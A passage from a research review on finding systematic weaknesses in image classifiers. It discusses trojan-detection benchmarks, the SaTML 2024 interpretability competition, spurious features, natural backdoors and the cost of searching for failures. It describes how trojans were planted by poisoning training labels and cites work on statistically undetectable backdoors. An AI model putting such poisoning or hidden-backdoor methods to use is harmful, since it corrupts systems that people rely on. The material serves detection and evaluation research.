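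| Style | Wood grain | Ladle → capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any → cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any → bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any → cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Doughnut | Any → spoonbill | 42.8% |

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture, in varying colours, at a random spot in about one training image in 3,000 and changed the image's label to the target. For a style trojan, they used a program to redraw the whole image in the style of another picture, such as one of jellybeans. For a natural-feature trojan, they changed only the labels. For example, they used a separate network to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled these as "cicada", changing about one training image in 1,500.

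Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one source class. Whenever the researchers added a green star to an image of a wallet and relabelled the image "orangutan", they also added a star to an image of some other object and kept its correct label. The network therefore had to learn the combination of star and wallet, as with the cat and the envelope.

The network learned the natural-feature trojans less reliably than the others. A fork in a photograph can be small or half hidden, and the network probably also saw correctly labelled forks that the detector had missed. The exact rates deserve some caution, because an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports rates of at least 50% for all but one of the natural-feature trojans.

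### Nine tools and a thousand people

Each tool produced pictures for a target class that the researchers specified. The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool finds the trigger once someone suspects "cicada", not whether it would detect a problem with that class in the first place.

Two of the eight tools make patches with BigGAN. One adjusts the generator's activations separately for each patch, as SNAFUE does in its first stage, and the other fine-tunes the generator. A third tool optimises a patch pixel by pixel. Four are versions of feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates either the output for the target class or chosen neurons in an inner layer. The Fourier versions build the image from waves, and the CPPN versions use a small network that computes a colour for each position. The eighth tool, TABOR, came from security research and was designed to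 reconstruct small triggers.

The researchers showed ten pictures per trojan to 100 people for each tool, and another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together. Everyone chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The wrong options often resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. For the apple, they included lettuce, berries and a bush. These are the average shares of correct answers:

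| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, fine-tuned | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualisation of the target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patch optimised by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
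| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualisation of inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualisation of the target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |

No tool reached 50% on average. SNAFUE and the two generator methods did well on natural features, even though those trojans were the weakest. BigGAN was trained on photographs of objects, so it can probably generate a sandwich more easily than an emoji, and SNAFUE's pool contains many photographs of food.

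None of the tools revealed the style trojans. TABOR's 27% was above chance, but it is probably an artifact of the survey. People had to choose an option, and Casper, Li and colleagues suspect that TABOR's pictures, which looked like random noise, happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones.

Patch trojans that work only on images of one source class were also hard to find. SNAFUE and the two generator methods averaged 24% on the green star and the strawberry, which are of this kind, compared with 56% on the emoji and the clownfish, which work on any image. Two trojans of each kind are too few to establish that class-specific trojans are harder to find in general. The benchmark also has no trojan in which an ordinary object makes the network misclassify images of only one source class, which would be the closest match to the cat on the envelope.

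The ranking of the best tools depends on which trojans were in the test. 98% of people identified the fork from the pictures made by adjusting the generator's activations, compared with 1% from the fine-tuned generator's pictures. Without that question, the fine-tuned generator would lead by 45% to 43%.

People who saw the pictures from all nine tools identified the trigger 49% of the time on average. This was the highest average, but its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one tool led more than two-thirds of people to the trigger. Picking the best tool for each of the 12 trojans would have given an average of 72%, so people who saw all the pictures apparently could not tell which ones to trust.

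The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, which compared the pictures with the eight options. Its average confidence in the right option was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool. The comparison is a little unfair, because CLIP judged each picture separately while people saw ten at once. Still, CLIP was no substitute for people in ranking these tools. CLIP dates from 2021, and a newer model might do better.

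Tools that highlight the influential parts of an image had an easier task and mostly failed at it. They only had to locate a patch trigger in images that already contained one. Of 16 such tools, only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the classifier's score changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

### Reading SNAFUE's score

Casper and colleagues' 2022 paper lists four trojan triggers among the images in SNAFUE's pool. The 2023 study describes a run with the four patch triggers in the pool as a separate version of the experiment, so it is unclear whether people in the survey saw pictures from that run. If they did, the score is too high, because someone looking for an unknown weakness can't add its trigger to the pool.

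With SNAFUE's pictures, 34% of people identified the emoji and 67% identified the clownfish, but the rates for the star and the strawberry were below chance. If the emoji and clownfish rates had been at chance, SNAFUE's average would have dropped only from 39% to 32%.

SNAFUE returned the exact trigger among its ten pictures for only two of the four trojans, even though each trigger fooled the network on more than 90% of images. It would almost certainly have kept all four triggers if it had tested them. So either the comparison of embeddings ranked the other two too low, or the filter removed them because the trojaned network gave the target class a high score when shown the trigger alone.

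Casper, Li and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the output. The survey also made the task easier by always including the right answer. It had no "none of these" option and no questions about an unaltered network, so the scores do not measure how often a tool's pictures would convince people of a trigger that does not exist.

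### The 2024 competition

From September 2023 to March 2024, the benchmark's organisers invited others to beat the 49% in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a $4,000 prize for the best new method, with 100 people judging each entry on the same 12 trojans. It also lists $1,000 for finding each of four natural-feature trojans that the organisers had planted in the network and kept secret.

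Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the four entries in the main contest, in order of their results:

1. RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) improves on the fine-tuned generator. It looks for differences between the predictions of the trojaned network and a clean one, and picks the most effective patches from several training runs. It set a new record.
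2. FEUD (Moore and colleagues) computes a rough patch, describes it in words with CLIP, and has a diffusion model redraw it more realistically.
3. TextCAVs (Angus Nicolson) returns words instead of pictures.
4. Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) draws varied images that the network associates with the target class. These tended to show the normal features of the class, which obscured the trojans.

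Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain how their method works without any pictures of the trigger. They train a linear map, h, that converts CLIP's embeddings into the embeddings of the network under test. For a phrase c and a class k, they then compute:

sensitivity = w_k · h(CLIP(c))

Here w_k is the list of weights the network's last layer uses to compute the score for class k, before the scores are scaled to add up to 1. If "fork" has a large positive value for "cicada", adding fork-like activity to the embedding raises the cicada score. Testing another word takes almost no time, so a person can try ideas as they think of them. For the competition, the automatic version ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was than a clean one.

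The secret trojans were a stricter test, because entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. They could use any means but had one guess per trojan:

| Secret trojan | Success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon → lawn mower | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot → drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
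| Chair → coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four of these flaws, including one that worked on fewer than a fifth of images. This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice scores, since almost nobody would name a chair as the trigger for the label "salmon" by guessing. However, both methods can compare the flawed network with a clean one. The ResNet18 that mislabels envelopes has no clean version, because its weakness came from ordinary training.

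SNAFUE's single success required an entrant, Hieu Minh Nguyen, to interpret its pictures. Two of the wrong guesses are plausible natural weaknesses, since barrels look like drums and boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags. If such pictures do mislead the network, SNAFUE found real weaknesses that nobody had planted, and the benchmark counted them as mistakes.

Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude that several methods can now help people find patch and natural-feature trojans, but that style trojans are still hard to find. This may be because of the tools themselves, or because people are asked to recognise a style from fragments of it.

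### Planted flaws after the competition

Nicolson and colleagues also planted a more realistic flaw in a network that detects five findings in chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device from the training images, so that a collapsed lung always appeared with a tube, a pacemaker or something similar. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by the network's sensitivity. Of the top 50 for "collapsed lung", 44 concerned devices and only two concerned the condition itself.

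For comparison, 13 of the top 50 sentences for a network trained on the full data also concerned devices. Some of these mentions probably reflect real hospital practice or noise in the method, so a few sentences about tubes would not have proved that the network was biased. Ordinary testing could have missed the flaw if the test images had the same bias as the training data. On such images, the biased network had an 81% chance of scoring a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without, compared with 68% on the normal test images.

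The US intelligence research agency IARPA studied trojans on a much larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which focused mainly on detecting whether a given model contained one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as models grew. This approach needs far more computation than looking for statistical oddities in the weights, which worked best on small models. The programme also found that models often pick up similar vulnerabilities from shortcuts in their training data, so a working trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

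## Do the weaknesses come from the training data or from one model?

Many classifiers have learned from the same ImageNet photographs. If a weakness comes from those photographs, most of these classifiers probably share it, and a single search could find it for all of them. An attacker could also search one classifier and use the result against another. If a weakness instead comes from how one classifier happened to turn out, each classifier needs its own search.

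Casper and colleagues think that SNAFUE finds weaknesses from both sources. They attribute two of their examples to bias in the dataset: the cats on envelopes, and the young children that make the network classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Photographs of tricycles presumably often include small children. They attribute the links between black and white birds and killer whales, parallel lines and spatulas, and red or orange cars and fiddler crabs to the network's own representations. In these cases, the network's embedding presumably hardly distinguishes two different things, such as a black and white bird and part of a killer whale.

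The researchers attacked only one ResNet18, so they could not check which weaknesses come from the training data and which from that model. The two sources are also hard to separate, because the network learned its detectors for black and white shapes from photographs, and another network trained on the same photographs may learn similar ones. To help separate them, researchers could test the patches on networks of other designs trained on the same photographs, and on networks of the same design trained on different photographs. Trying SNAFUE's 3,451 successful patches on a second network, with 50 images each, would take about 173,000 classifications, less than a thousandth of the number in the original search.

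### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) made both comparisons for a related kind of weakness. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a network predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder makes ImageNet classifiers predict "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Networks even predicted "hummingbird" for photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the classes.

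To find such features, the researchers took a ResNet50 from an earlier study by three of them and two colleagues, which had trained it to resist computed noise. They multiplied each entry of an image's embedding by the weight that the last layer gives it for class k. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the training images of that class differ most. This splits the weighted sum for the class into separate contributions:

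f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

For hummingbirds, one of these directions corresponded to feeders. For each direction, a program started from a plain grey picture and changed it to increase α. A person then looked at the resulting pictures for ten directions per class, along with the training photographs with the highest α. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, in 233 classes.

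For 100 of these features, the researchers collected 75 real photographs each that showed the feature without the object. They scored a network by the probability that it gives a real hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" score than it gives a picture with only the feeder or red flowers. A network that ignores the feature would score 1. These are averages over the 100 features:

| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | Trained on ImageNet-21k first |
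|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on it penalizes a network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird. For both designs, this extra training closed roughly half of the gap to a perfect score. Training on more pictures without such labels was no better. Networks trained on billions of captioned web images scored between 0.879 and 0.912.

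Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set, but their figures are also consistent with a large effect from the network. VOLO-D5, another design trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.882, which made its gap to a perfect score 40% smaller than ConvNeXt-L's. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the photographs. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks misclassified it, and one of the four was a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L.

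This selection also leaves the collection with mostly shared errors, so it cannot show what proportion of one network's errors other networks share. An earlier step gives a rough lower limit. For each class, the researchers examined the 625 photographs with the most of the feature among those that the ResNet50 assigned to that class. Between 77 (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car") did not show the object and also fooled three other networks. That is 12% to 29% of the photographs, and the share among the ResNet50's errors must be higher, since some of the 625 did show the object.

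The researchers also found that a repair developed on one network helped others, though less. Their method, SpuFix, subtracts the positive contributions of the harmful directions from the class's weighted sum. To repair another network, it looks for the direction that correlates with each original one across the training images. The repair closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score for the ResNet50, on which the search was run, a fifth for VOLO-D5 and a twelfth for ConvNeXt-L.

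### How far natural backdoors transfer

A natural backdoor is a feature that acts like a trojan trigger although nobody planted it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) define it as a fixed way of changing pictures that makes an accurate network give most of them the target label, while a person would still give them the original label. They searched 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one case, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the VGG16 network assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class.

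The search computes its triggers by optimisation, and many look like noise, odd colours or distortions, so the results are only indirect evidence about cats and envelopes. However, Tao and colleagues did test triggers on several networks, using eight classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They computed four triggers that worked on three of the networks at once, then tried them on the other five. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the images. The weakest, which changed the general style of the picture, still worked on about half of the images in three of the networks.

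The researchers compare these rates with the 10% expected from random guessing. An unoptimised patch or distortion of similar strength would be a better baseline, because a network may favour one class whenever a picture is damaged. The researchers also compute each trigger on three networks, which favours patterns that many networks share. The test shows that shared triggers exist, but a trigger computed on one network may transfer less well.

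*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, includes such tests. The researchers trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and computed a trigger for each network. The triggers worked on 92% to 95% of images when tested on the networks they were computed for, and on 81% to 96% when tested on the other two. All three triggers were mostly blue pixels. The weakness evidently does not depend on a few particular photographs. However, any two of the training sets shared about four-fifths of their images, so the experiment does not show what happens when the data are substantially different.

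Changing the design of the network had a larger effect. Triggers computed on two networks from the same family usually worked better within that family than outside it. Triggers from a ResNet50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into squares and compares them with one another. But a trigger that made the transformer label 80% of dogs as cats also made the ResNet50 label 72% of dogs as cats.

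The ResNet50's triggers looked like random pixels, while the transformer's contained features of the target class. This probably explains why only the transformer's trigger worked on both networks. But those features also make the trigger weaker evidence of a shared flaw. If a patch contains parts of a cat, both networks may classify the image as "cat" because they correctly detect those parts.

Tao and colleagues also retrained a ResNet18 with other settings and tried the old triggers on it. Training on smaller batches of images reduced the triggers' success by about 20%, but they still worked on at least roughly half of the images. The training procedure therefore affects how strong a weakness becomes, even with the same data and model design.

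### Starting from the data

Most of these searches begin with a trained network, so they may favour patterns that this particular network uses. In *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026), Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski start from ImageNet itself. They look for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, use statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance, and add the remaining patterns to pictures. These patterns change the predictions of several kinds of network, and push them towards particular classes more than general damage to the picture does.

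This is more direct evidence for the role of the data, because constructing the patterns doesn't involve a network. However, a pattern can predictably raise a class's score without often changing the label, so the finding doesn't show that these patterns work as well as SNAFUE's patches. A statistical pattern also may not be an object a person could name.

Another approach is to change the data and retrain the same kind of model. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a program that draws boxes around signs of disease on leaves. The training boxes for one disease, mosaic virus, were unusually large, typically covering 43% of the picture. On photographs of other plants, the program mistakenly reported mosaic virus 5,379 times. When the researchers shrank the training boxes to about 11% of the picture and retrained the program, these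 false reports fell by 66%, to 1,805.

When they removed the disease from the training data entirely, those errors disappeared, but false reports of other diseases rose from 3,797 to 7,056, replacing about 60% of the errors removed. The data strongly influenced which wrong answer the program gave, but most of its tendency to find some disease on an unfamiliar plant remained. Similarly, if someone tried to repair ImageNet by deleting the tricycles with children, the classifier might give the tandem another wrong label.

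Errors that many designs share are also a sign that the data matter. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (September 2026) compared ten kinds of network that classified each pixel of hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. Of the pixels that at least one network got wrong, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. The number of misclassified pixels fell as the number of networks that got them wrong rose to six, then increased again at nine and ten. This is what one would expect if some errors come from individual networks and others from the data. But a shared error does not have to involve a spurious feature, because two materials may look alike to the sensor.

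*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives an example from medical imaging in which the feature is recognisable. It examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which regions of a picture influence one another. Each of three transformers had a head that focused on annotation marks at the edges of chest X-rays instead of on the lungs, in 62%, 80% and 88% of 200 images. However, a large transformer has hundreds of heads, and attention to a mark does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. Covering the marks and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a stronger test.

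### Weaknesses that other models do not share

The clearest evidence for model-specific weaknesses comes from computed patterns. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty pictures, each optimised so that a network's embedding of it matches the embedding of a chosen target. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the target was the top match in 93.9% of cases. For the same pictures, the rate was only 0.6% with DINOv3 and 1.1% with CLIP ViT-B/32, which differs from ViT-B/16 mainly in dividing pictures into larger squares.

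Attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer also transfer less easily than attacks that aim for any wrong answer, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon noted in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). SNAFUE's success rate counts only the target class. A cat might therefore make another network misclassify the envelope, but as something other than "carton". The attack would then count as a failure even though the two networks partly shared the weakness.

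Networks can also differ in their use of recognisable features. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares networks on Spawrious, a dataset in which each of four dog breeds has its own background in the training images and a different one in the test images. The paper's method computes a few synthetic images to replace a whole training set. When the researchers computed them with a network called MoCo-v3, only the backgrounds were clear, and the network did poorly on the test. The backgrounds were equally misleading for every network, but MoCo-v3 seems to have been especially prone to rely on them.

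*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares two accurate classifiers, a ResNet and SWAG, on a task involving glasses. The two relied on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. SWAG was first trained on a huge collection of photographs with hashtags, so that earlier data may explain some of the difference, even though the two networks share their final training set.

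These results suggest that recognisable features linked to a label in the training data are often shared between networks, although networks depend on them to different degrees. Noise-like patterns are much more likely to be specific to one network. Consistent with this, networks other than the one searched also misclassified many of the pictures found with image generators.

SNAFUE's patches are photographs, but the program selects them for their resemblance to patterns computed against one ResNet18, so the weaknesses they reveal could come from the training data or from that model. The effect of children on tandem bicycles is a good candidate for a weakness shared with other networks, because its likely cause is in the training photographs. The source of the link between red cars and fiddler crabs is harder to identify. Other networks may also have learned to associate the cars' colours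 with the crab, or the link may depend on how this ResNet18 combines its 512 detectors.

### When is a find a bug?

A weakness that clearly comes from the data may still not be a defect. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) gives the example of a tennis ball. Adding one to a photograph of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label the image "tennis ball". This happens with many images, and the new label is predictable, so the ball fits most definitions of a backdoor trigger. But nobody altered the training data, and the classifier has learned what a tennis ball looks like, as intended.

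They also did the reverse, planting a trigger that looks natural. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and left the labels unchanged, so a person inspecting the training set would find correctly labelled cats in hats. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to another image.

They argue that a planted trigger and a natural feature have the same form: a pattern that appears in some training images and helps to predict their label. To decide that someone added the pattern, a program would need a description of which patterns ordinary photographs contain and how often, and nobody has one. Every method for detecting planted triggers must therefore assume something, for example that the trigger is small or that the altered images have unusual embeddings. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger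 that violates it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the average result on images with the feature after training on exactly k other images that have it. A strong feature needs few examples to have a large effect. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. To illustrate the measure, the researchers put a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave those images the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data.

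Full access to the network does not always help either. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone who trains a network can hide a backdoor in its weights while keeping the network statistically almost indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently find the inputs that exploit the backdoor. Such a backdoor would be specific to one model, and a search like SNAFUE's would not reveal it.

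These arguments concern where a feature came from, not whether the classifier's answer is wrong. A person can often settle the second question by looking at the picture. In the tennis ball example, the picture does contain a tennis ball, so the only dispute is which object should get the single label. "Hummingbird" is wrong for the picture of bees on a feeder because there is no hummingbird in it. "Carton" is also clearly wrong for the cat on the envelope, since neither is a carton.

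It is harder to decide whether the classifier should stop using the feature. A child is reasonable evidence for a tricycle when most of the vehicle is hidden. When Neuhaus and colleagues repaired their ResNet50, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 percentage points. Several of the new errors involved classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", whose objects often lie outside the cropped test image. The network had previously classified these pictures correctly by using the surroundings. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) similarly found that a network's accuracy was closely tied to its vulnerability to computed attacks. A classifier that guesses "puck" from an ice rink may be more useful for sorting holiday photographs, but one that has to confirm an object is present should not guess it from the background.

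## What limits a search across many pairs of classes?

SNAFUE's search across ImageNet covered 5,000 of the 999,000 possible class pairs, or 0.5%. Casper and colleagues chose the pairs that ResNet18 was most likely to confuse, so weaknesses are probably less common among the rest, though the rest could still contain more of them in total. In the test from clothing to traffic, one pair in 100 had a patch that worked on at least half of the images. At that rate, the 994,000 untested pairs would include nearly 10,000 with such a patch, ten times the 963 that the search found. This is a rough guess, because with a single success the true rate could be from about 0.03% to 5%.

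### The cost of testing patches

For each pair of classes, SNAFUE computes 30 synthetic patches, each in 64 steps of 32 insertions, which makes 61,440 insertions. Each insertion also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the result changes with each adjustable number and usually takes about twice as long as classifying the image. Testing each of 300 photographs on 50 source images adds 15,000 insertions without a backward pass. Testing all 265,457 pictures in the pool this way would take 13.3 million insertions.

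| Insertions needed | One pair | 5,000 pairs | 999,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, computing patches | 61,440 | 307 million | 61 billion |
| SNAFUE, testing photographs | 15,000 | 75 million | 15 billion |
| Every picture, starting again for each pair | 13.3 million | 66 billion | 13 trillion |
| Every picture, reusing the results | 13.3 million | 13.3 billion | 13.3 billion |

The last row is possible because the classifier returns scores for all 1,000 classes every time it runs. A program that has pasted every picture into the 50 envelope images can check the same results for "carton", "ambulance" and any other target. It needs new insertions only for a new source class. SNAFUE can't reuse its main computation this way, because it creates each synthetic patch for one target.

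If a graphics card classifies 5,000 images per second and a backward pass takes as long as two classifications, SNAFUE would need about two days for the 5,000 pairs and 15 months for all 999,000, excluding the image generator's time. Testing every picture would take one month in either case, or one day with 31 such cards. SNAFUE is therefore much faster for a selection of pairs, but testing every picture is faster for a complete search with this pool.

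The simpler method has two disadvantages. It chooses the best ten from 265,457 pictures instead of 300, so chance affects the result more and the winners would need testing on new source images. Its running time also grows in proportion to the number of pictures. With five billion pictures, the complete search would take the same card about 1,600 years, whereas SNAFUE would need only 12 more days to compute the additional embeddings.

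### Fewer synthetic patches, more photographs

In Casper and colleagues' test on 100 random class pairs, testing more photographs improved SNAFUE's results, but computing more than four synthetic patches hardly helped.

Training four synthetic patches per pair instead of 30 would cut the training insertions from 61,440 to 8,192. The program could use the 53,248 saved insertions to test another 1,065 photographs, or about 3,200 if backward passes are counted too. However, the published averages cover only the ten most successful of the 100 attacks, so they don't show whether extra synthetic patches would help on harder pairs.

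SNAFUE can also miss a second weakness when its synthetic patches are too similar. If cats are the easiest way to make the classifier mistake an envelope for a carton, all 30 patches may resemble cats. SNAFUE would then miss parcel tape, even if photographs of tape worked nearly as well. Computing more patches in the same way would not solve this.

Casper and colleagues suggest making the synthetic patches more diverse, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is from Jain, Yang and colleagues, who rewarded new kinds of question. This broadened their search, but the share of wrong answers fell. SNAFUE would also have to weight the embeddings differently, because its current weighting suppresses features that only some of the synthetic patches share.

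### Rare errors in generated images

A search with an image generator becomes expensive when the error is rare. Wiles and colleagues generated images from each prompt until the ResNet50 had given the target label 20 times. They then divided 20 by the number of images to get the error rate. At a rate of p, this takes about 20/p images, which agrees with the numbers they report:

| Source → target | Images with the plain prompt | Rate | Images with the added phrase | Rate |
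|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat → snow leopard | 9.1 million | 0.00022% | 625,000 | 0.0032% |
| Fly → bee | 1.4 million | 0.0014% | 2,800 | 0.72% |
| Crayfish → chainlink fence | 4.3 million | 0.00047% | 1,200 | 1.73% |

The three pairs took 15.4 million images, 96% of them from the plain prompts. Stopping after a fixed number of errors makes the relative uncertainty the same for rare and common errors. With 20 errors, the true rate is very probably between 0.6 and 1.5 times the estimate.

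Showing that the flower matters doesn't require such precision. If the classifier labels none of 20,000 fly images from the plain prompt "bee", the rate is very probably below 3/20,000, or 0.015%, far below 0.72%. Wiles and colleagues used this limit in their significance tests.

This shortcut works only once there is a phrase to test. The search bases its captions on errors that occur with the plain prompt, and finding a single Persian cat labelled "snow leopard" takes about 450,000 images on average. A search that accepts any wrong label needs only about 900 images per error, but then the researcher cannot choose the target. Steering the generator towards the target, as Collins and colleagues did, requires fewer images, but the researcher can no longer measure how often the error occurs without steering.

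### Features missing from the pool

SNAFUE can find only features that appear in its 265,457 pictures, however much computing power it uses. Image generators can draw many things that such a pool lacks, but they also leave some things out. Wiles and colleagues mention an ImageNet training photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky. A generator prompted for a realistic photograph of a lawnmower would almost never draw that.

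The most thoroughly tested remedy is to search a much larger pool of images. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images, for pictures that mislead vision-language models. For example, it looked for pictures without a leopard for which a model answered "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?"

Like SNAFUE, their program first computes artificial images and then looks for similar real ones. It starts from 50 scene descriptions written by a language model and adjusts an image generator's input to minimise

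L = −log P(yes) − log(1 − D)

Here P(yes) is the probability that the model under test answers "yes", and D is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. The second term penalises images that show an actual leopard. For each artificial image, the program retrieves 20 similar web images and keeps those that fool the model and in which the detector finds no leopard. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each kept image to check that the error recurs, and groups the successful images by similarity.

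Across 380 objects and three models, the search found more than 950,000 images in about 19,000 groups. One model, PaliGemma, mistakenly detected leopards in pictures of beads. A larger pool can also contain more specific pictures. One of the smaller collections includes trees, for example, but only baobab trees made the model detect a sausage. The artificial images also helped, leading to 3,895 groups for PaliGemma, compared with 1,892 when the program searched with the written descriptions alone.

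The detector was fairly reliable. When people checked ten images for each object, 5.2% contained the object after all and another 7.8% were ambiguous. But the search has no source class, so it can find an error on a cat beside an envelope only if someone has posted such a picture online. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find every systematic error, because some kinds of image are too rare to form a group even in this collection.

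### Combinations of three or more features

SNAFUE pastes one picture at a time, so it does not test whether a classifier mistakes an envelope for a carton only when both a cat and a ribbon are pasted on it. The pool contains 35 billion pairs of pictures. Testing all of them on 50 envelopes, which covers only one source class, would take 1.8 trillion insertions, or about 11 years on the card in the earlier example. Adding a third picture would multiply this by nearly 90,000. Faster computers therefore help only a little, and researchers have to decide which combinations to skip.

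PromptAttack does this with combinatorial testing. *FailureAtlas*, a study of image generators by Chen and colleagues, instead arranges prompts in a tree, with an object such as "dog" at the root, one attribute added at the next level and a second attribute below that. If the generator fails on a prompt such as "dog" or "jumping dog", the program skips every longer prompt that adds to it.

The full tree has about 7.36 million prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, skipping reduced the third level to 4.2% of its original size. The program also trained a small network to predict which of the remaining prompts would fail and tested those first, which roughly doubled the speed. After about 65,000 prompts at the third level, it had found 50,000 failures. The whole search still took about 11 million images, at 25 per prompt.

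This method would save much less on a good classifier. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on most prompts with one attribute, so the program could skip nearly everything below them. If a classifier failed on only 5% of such combinations, and the failures were independent, about 90% of the third level would still need testing. The prediction step could still help if failures follow a pattern the small network can learn.

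Skipping also assumes that extra detail never makes the task easier. Chen and colleagues consider exceptions rare for generators. They may be more common for classifiers, since an added feature can point to the correct class. A classifier that misclassifies a fly on a flower may recognise it when the picture also contains a fly swatter.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Wiles and colleagues point out that their search can demonstrate failures but cannot prove that none remain. A long list of weaknesses is also hard to interpret, because it could be nearly complete or a small fraction of the total.

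Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied one of their tools, the Good–Turing estimate, to software testing. I. J. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes. If n random observations include s kinds that occurred exactly once, then

estimated probability that the next observation is of a new kind = s / n

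If many kinds have appeared only once, many others probably have not appeared yet. Suppose a company collects 1,000 random errors from a classifier in use and sorts them by cause, and 40 causes occur only once. The estimated chance that the next error has a new cause is 40/1,000, or 4%. If the classifier errs on 10% of images, about 0.4% of images would produce an error with a new cause.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends this estimate for deciding when to release software. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative one. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 observations, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of trials. A company that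 wanted a safe limit would have to add a margin for sampling error.

The estimate also needs observations drawn at random from real use. SNAFUE's results were not drawn at random, because the researchers chose easily confused pairs and the program selected the most effective patches. Böhme used random inputs from a testing program rather than real use, so s/n there estimates how likely the next test is to reveal something new. This can help a researcher decide when to stop searching, but it does not measure the risk to users.

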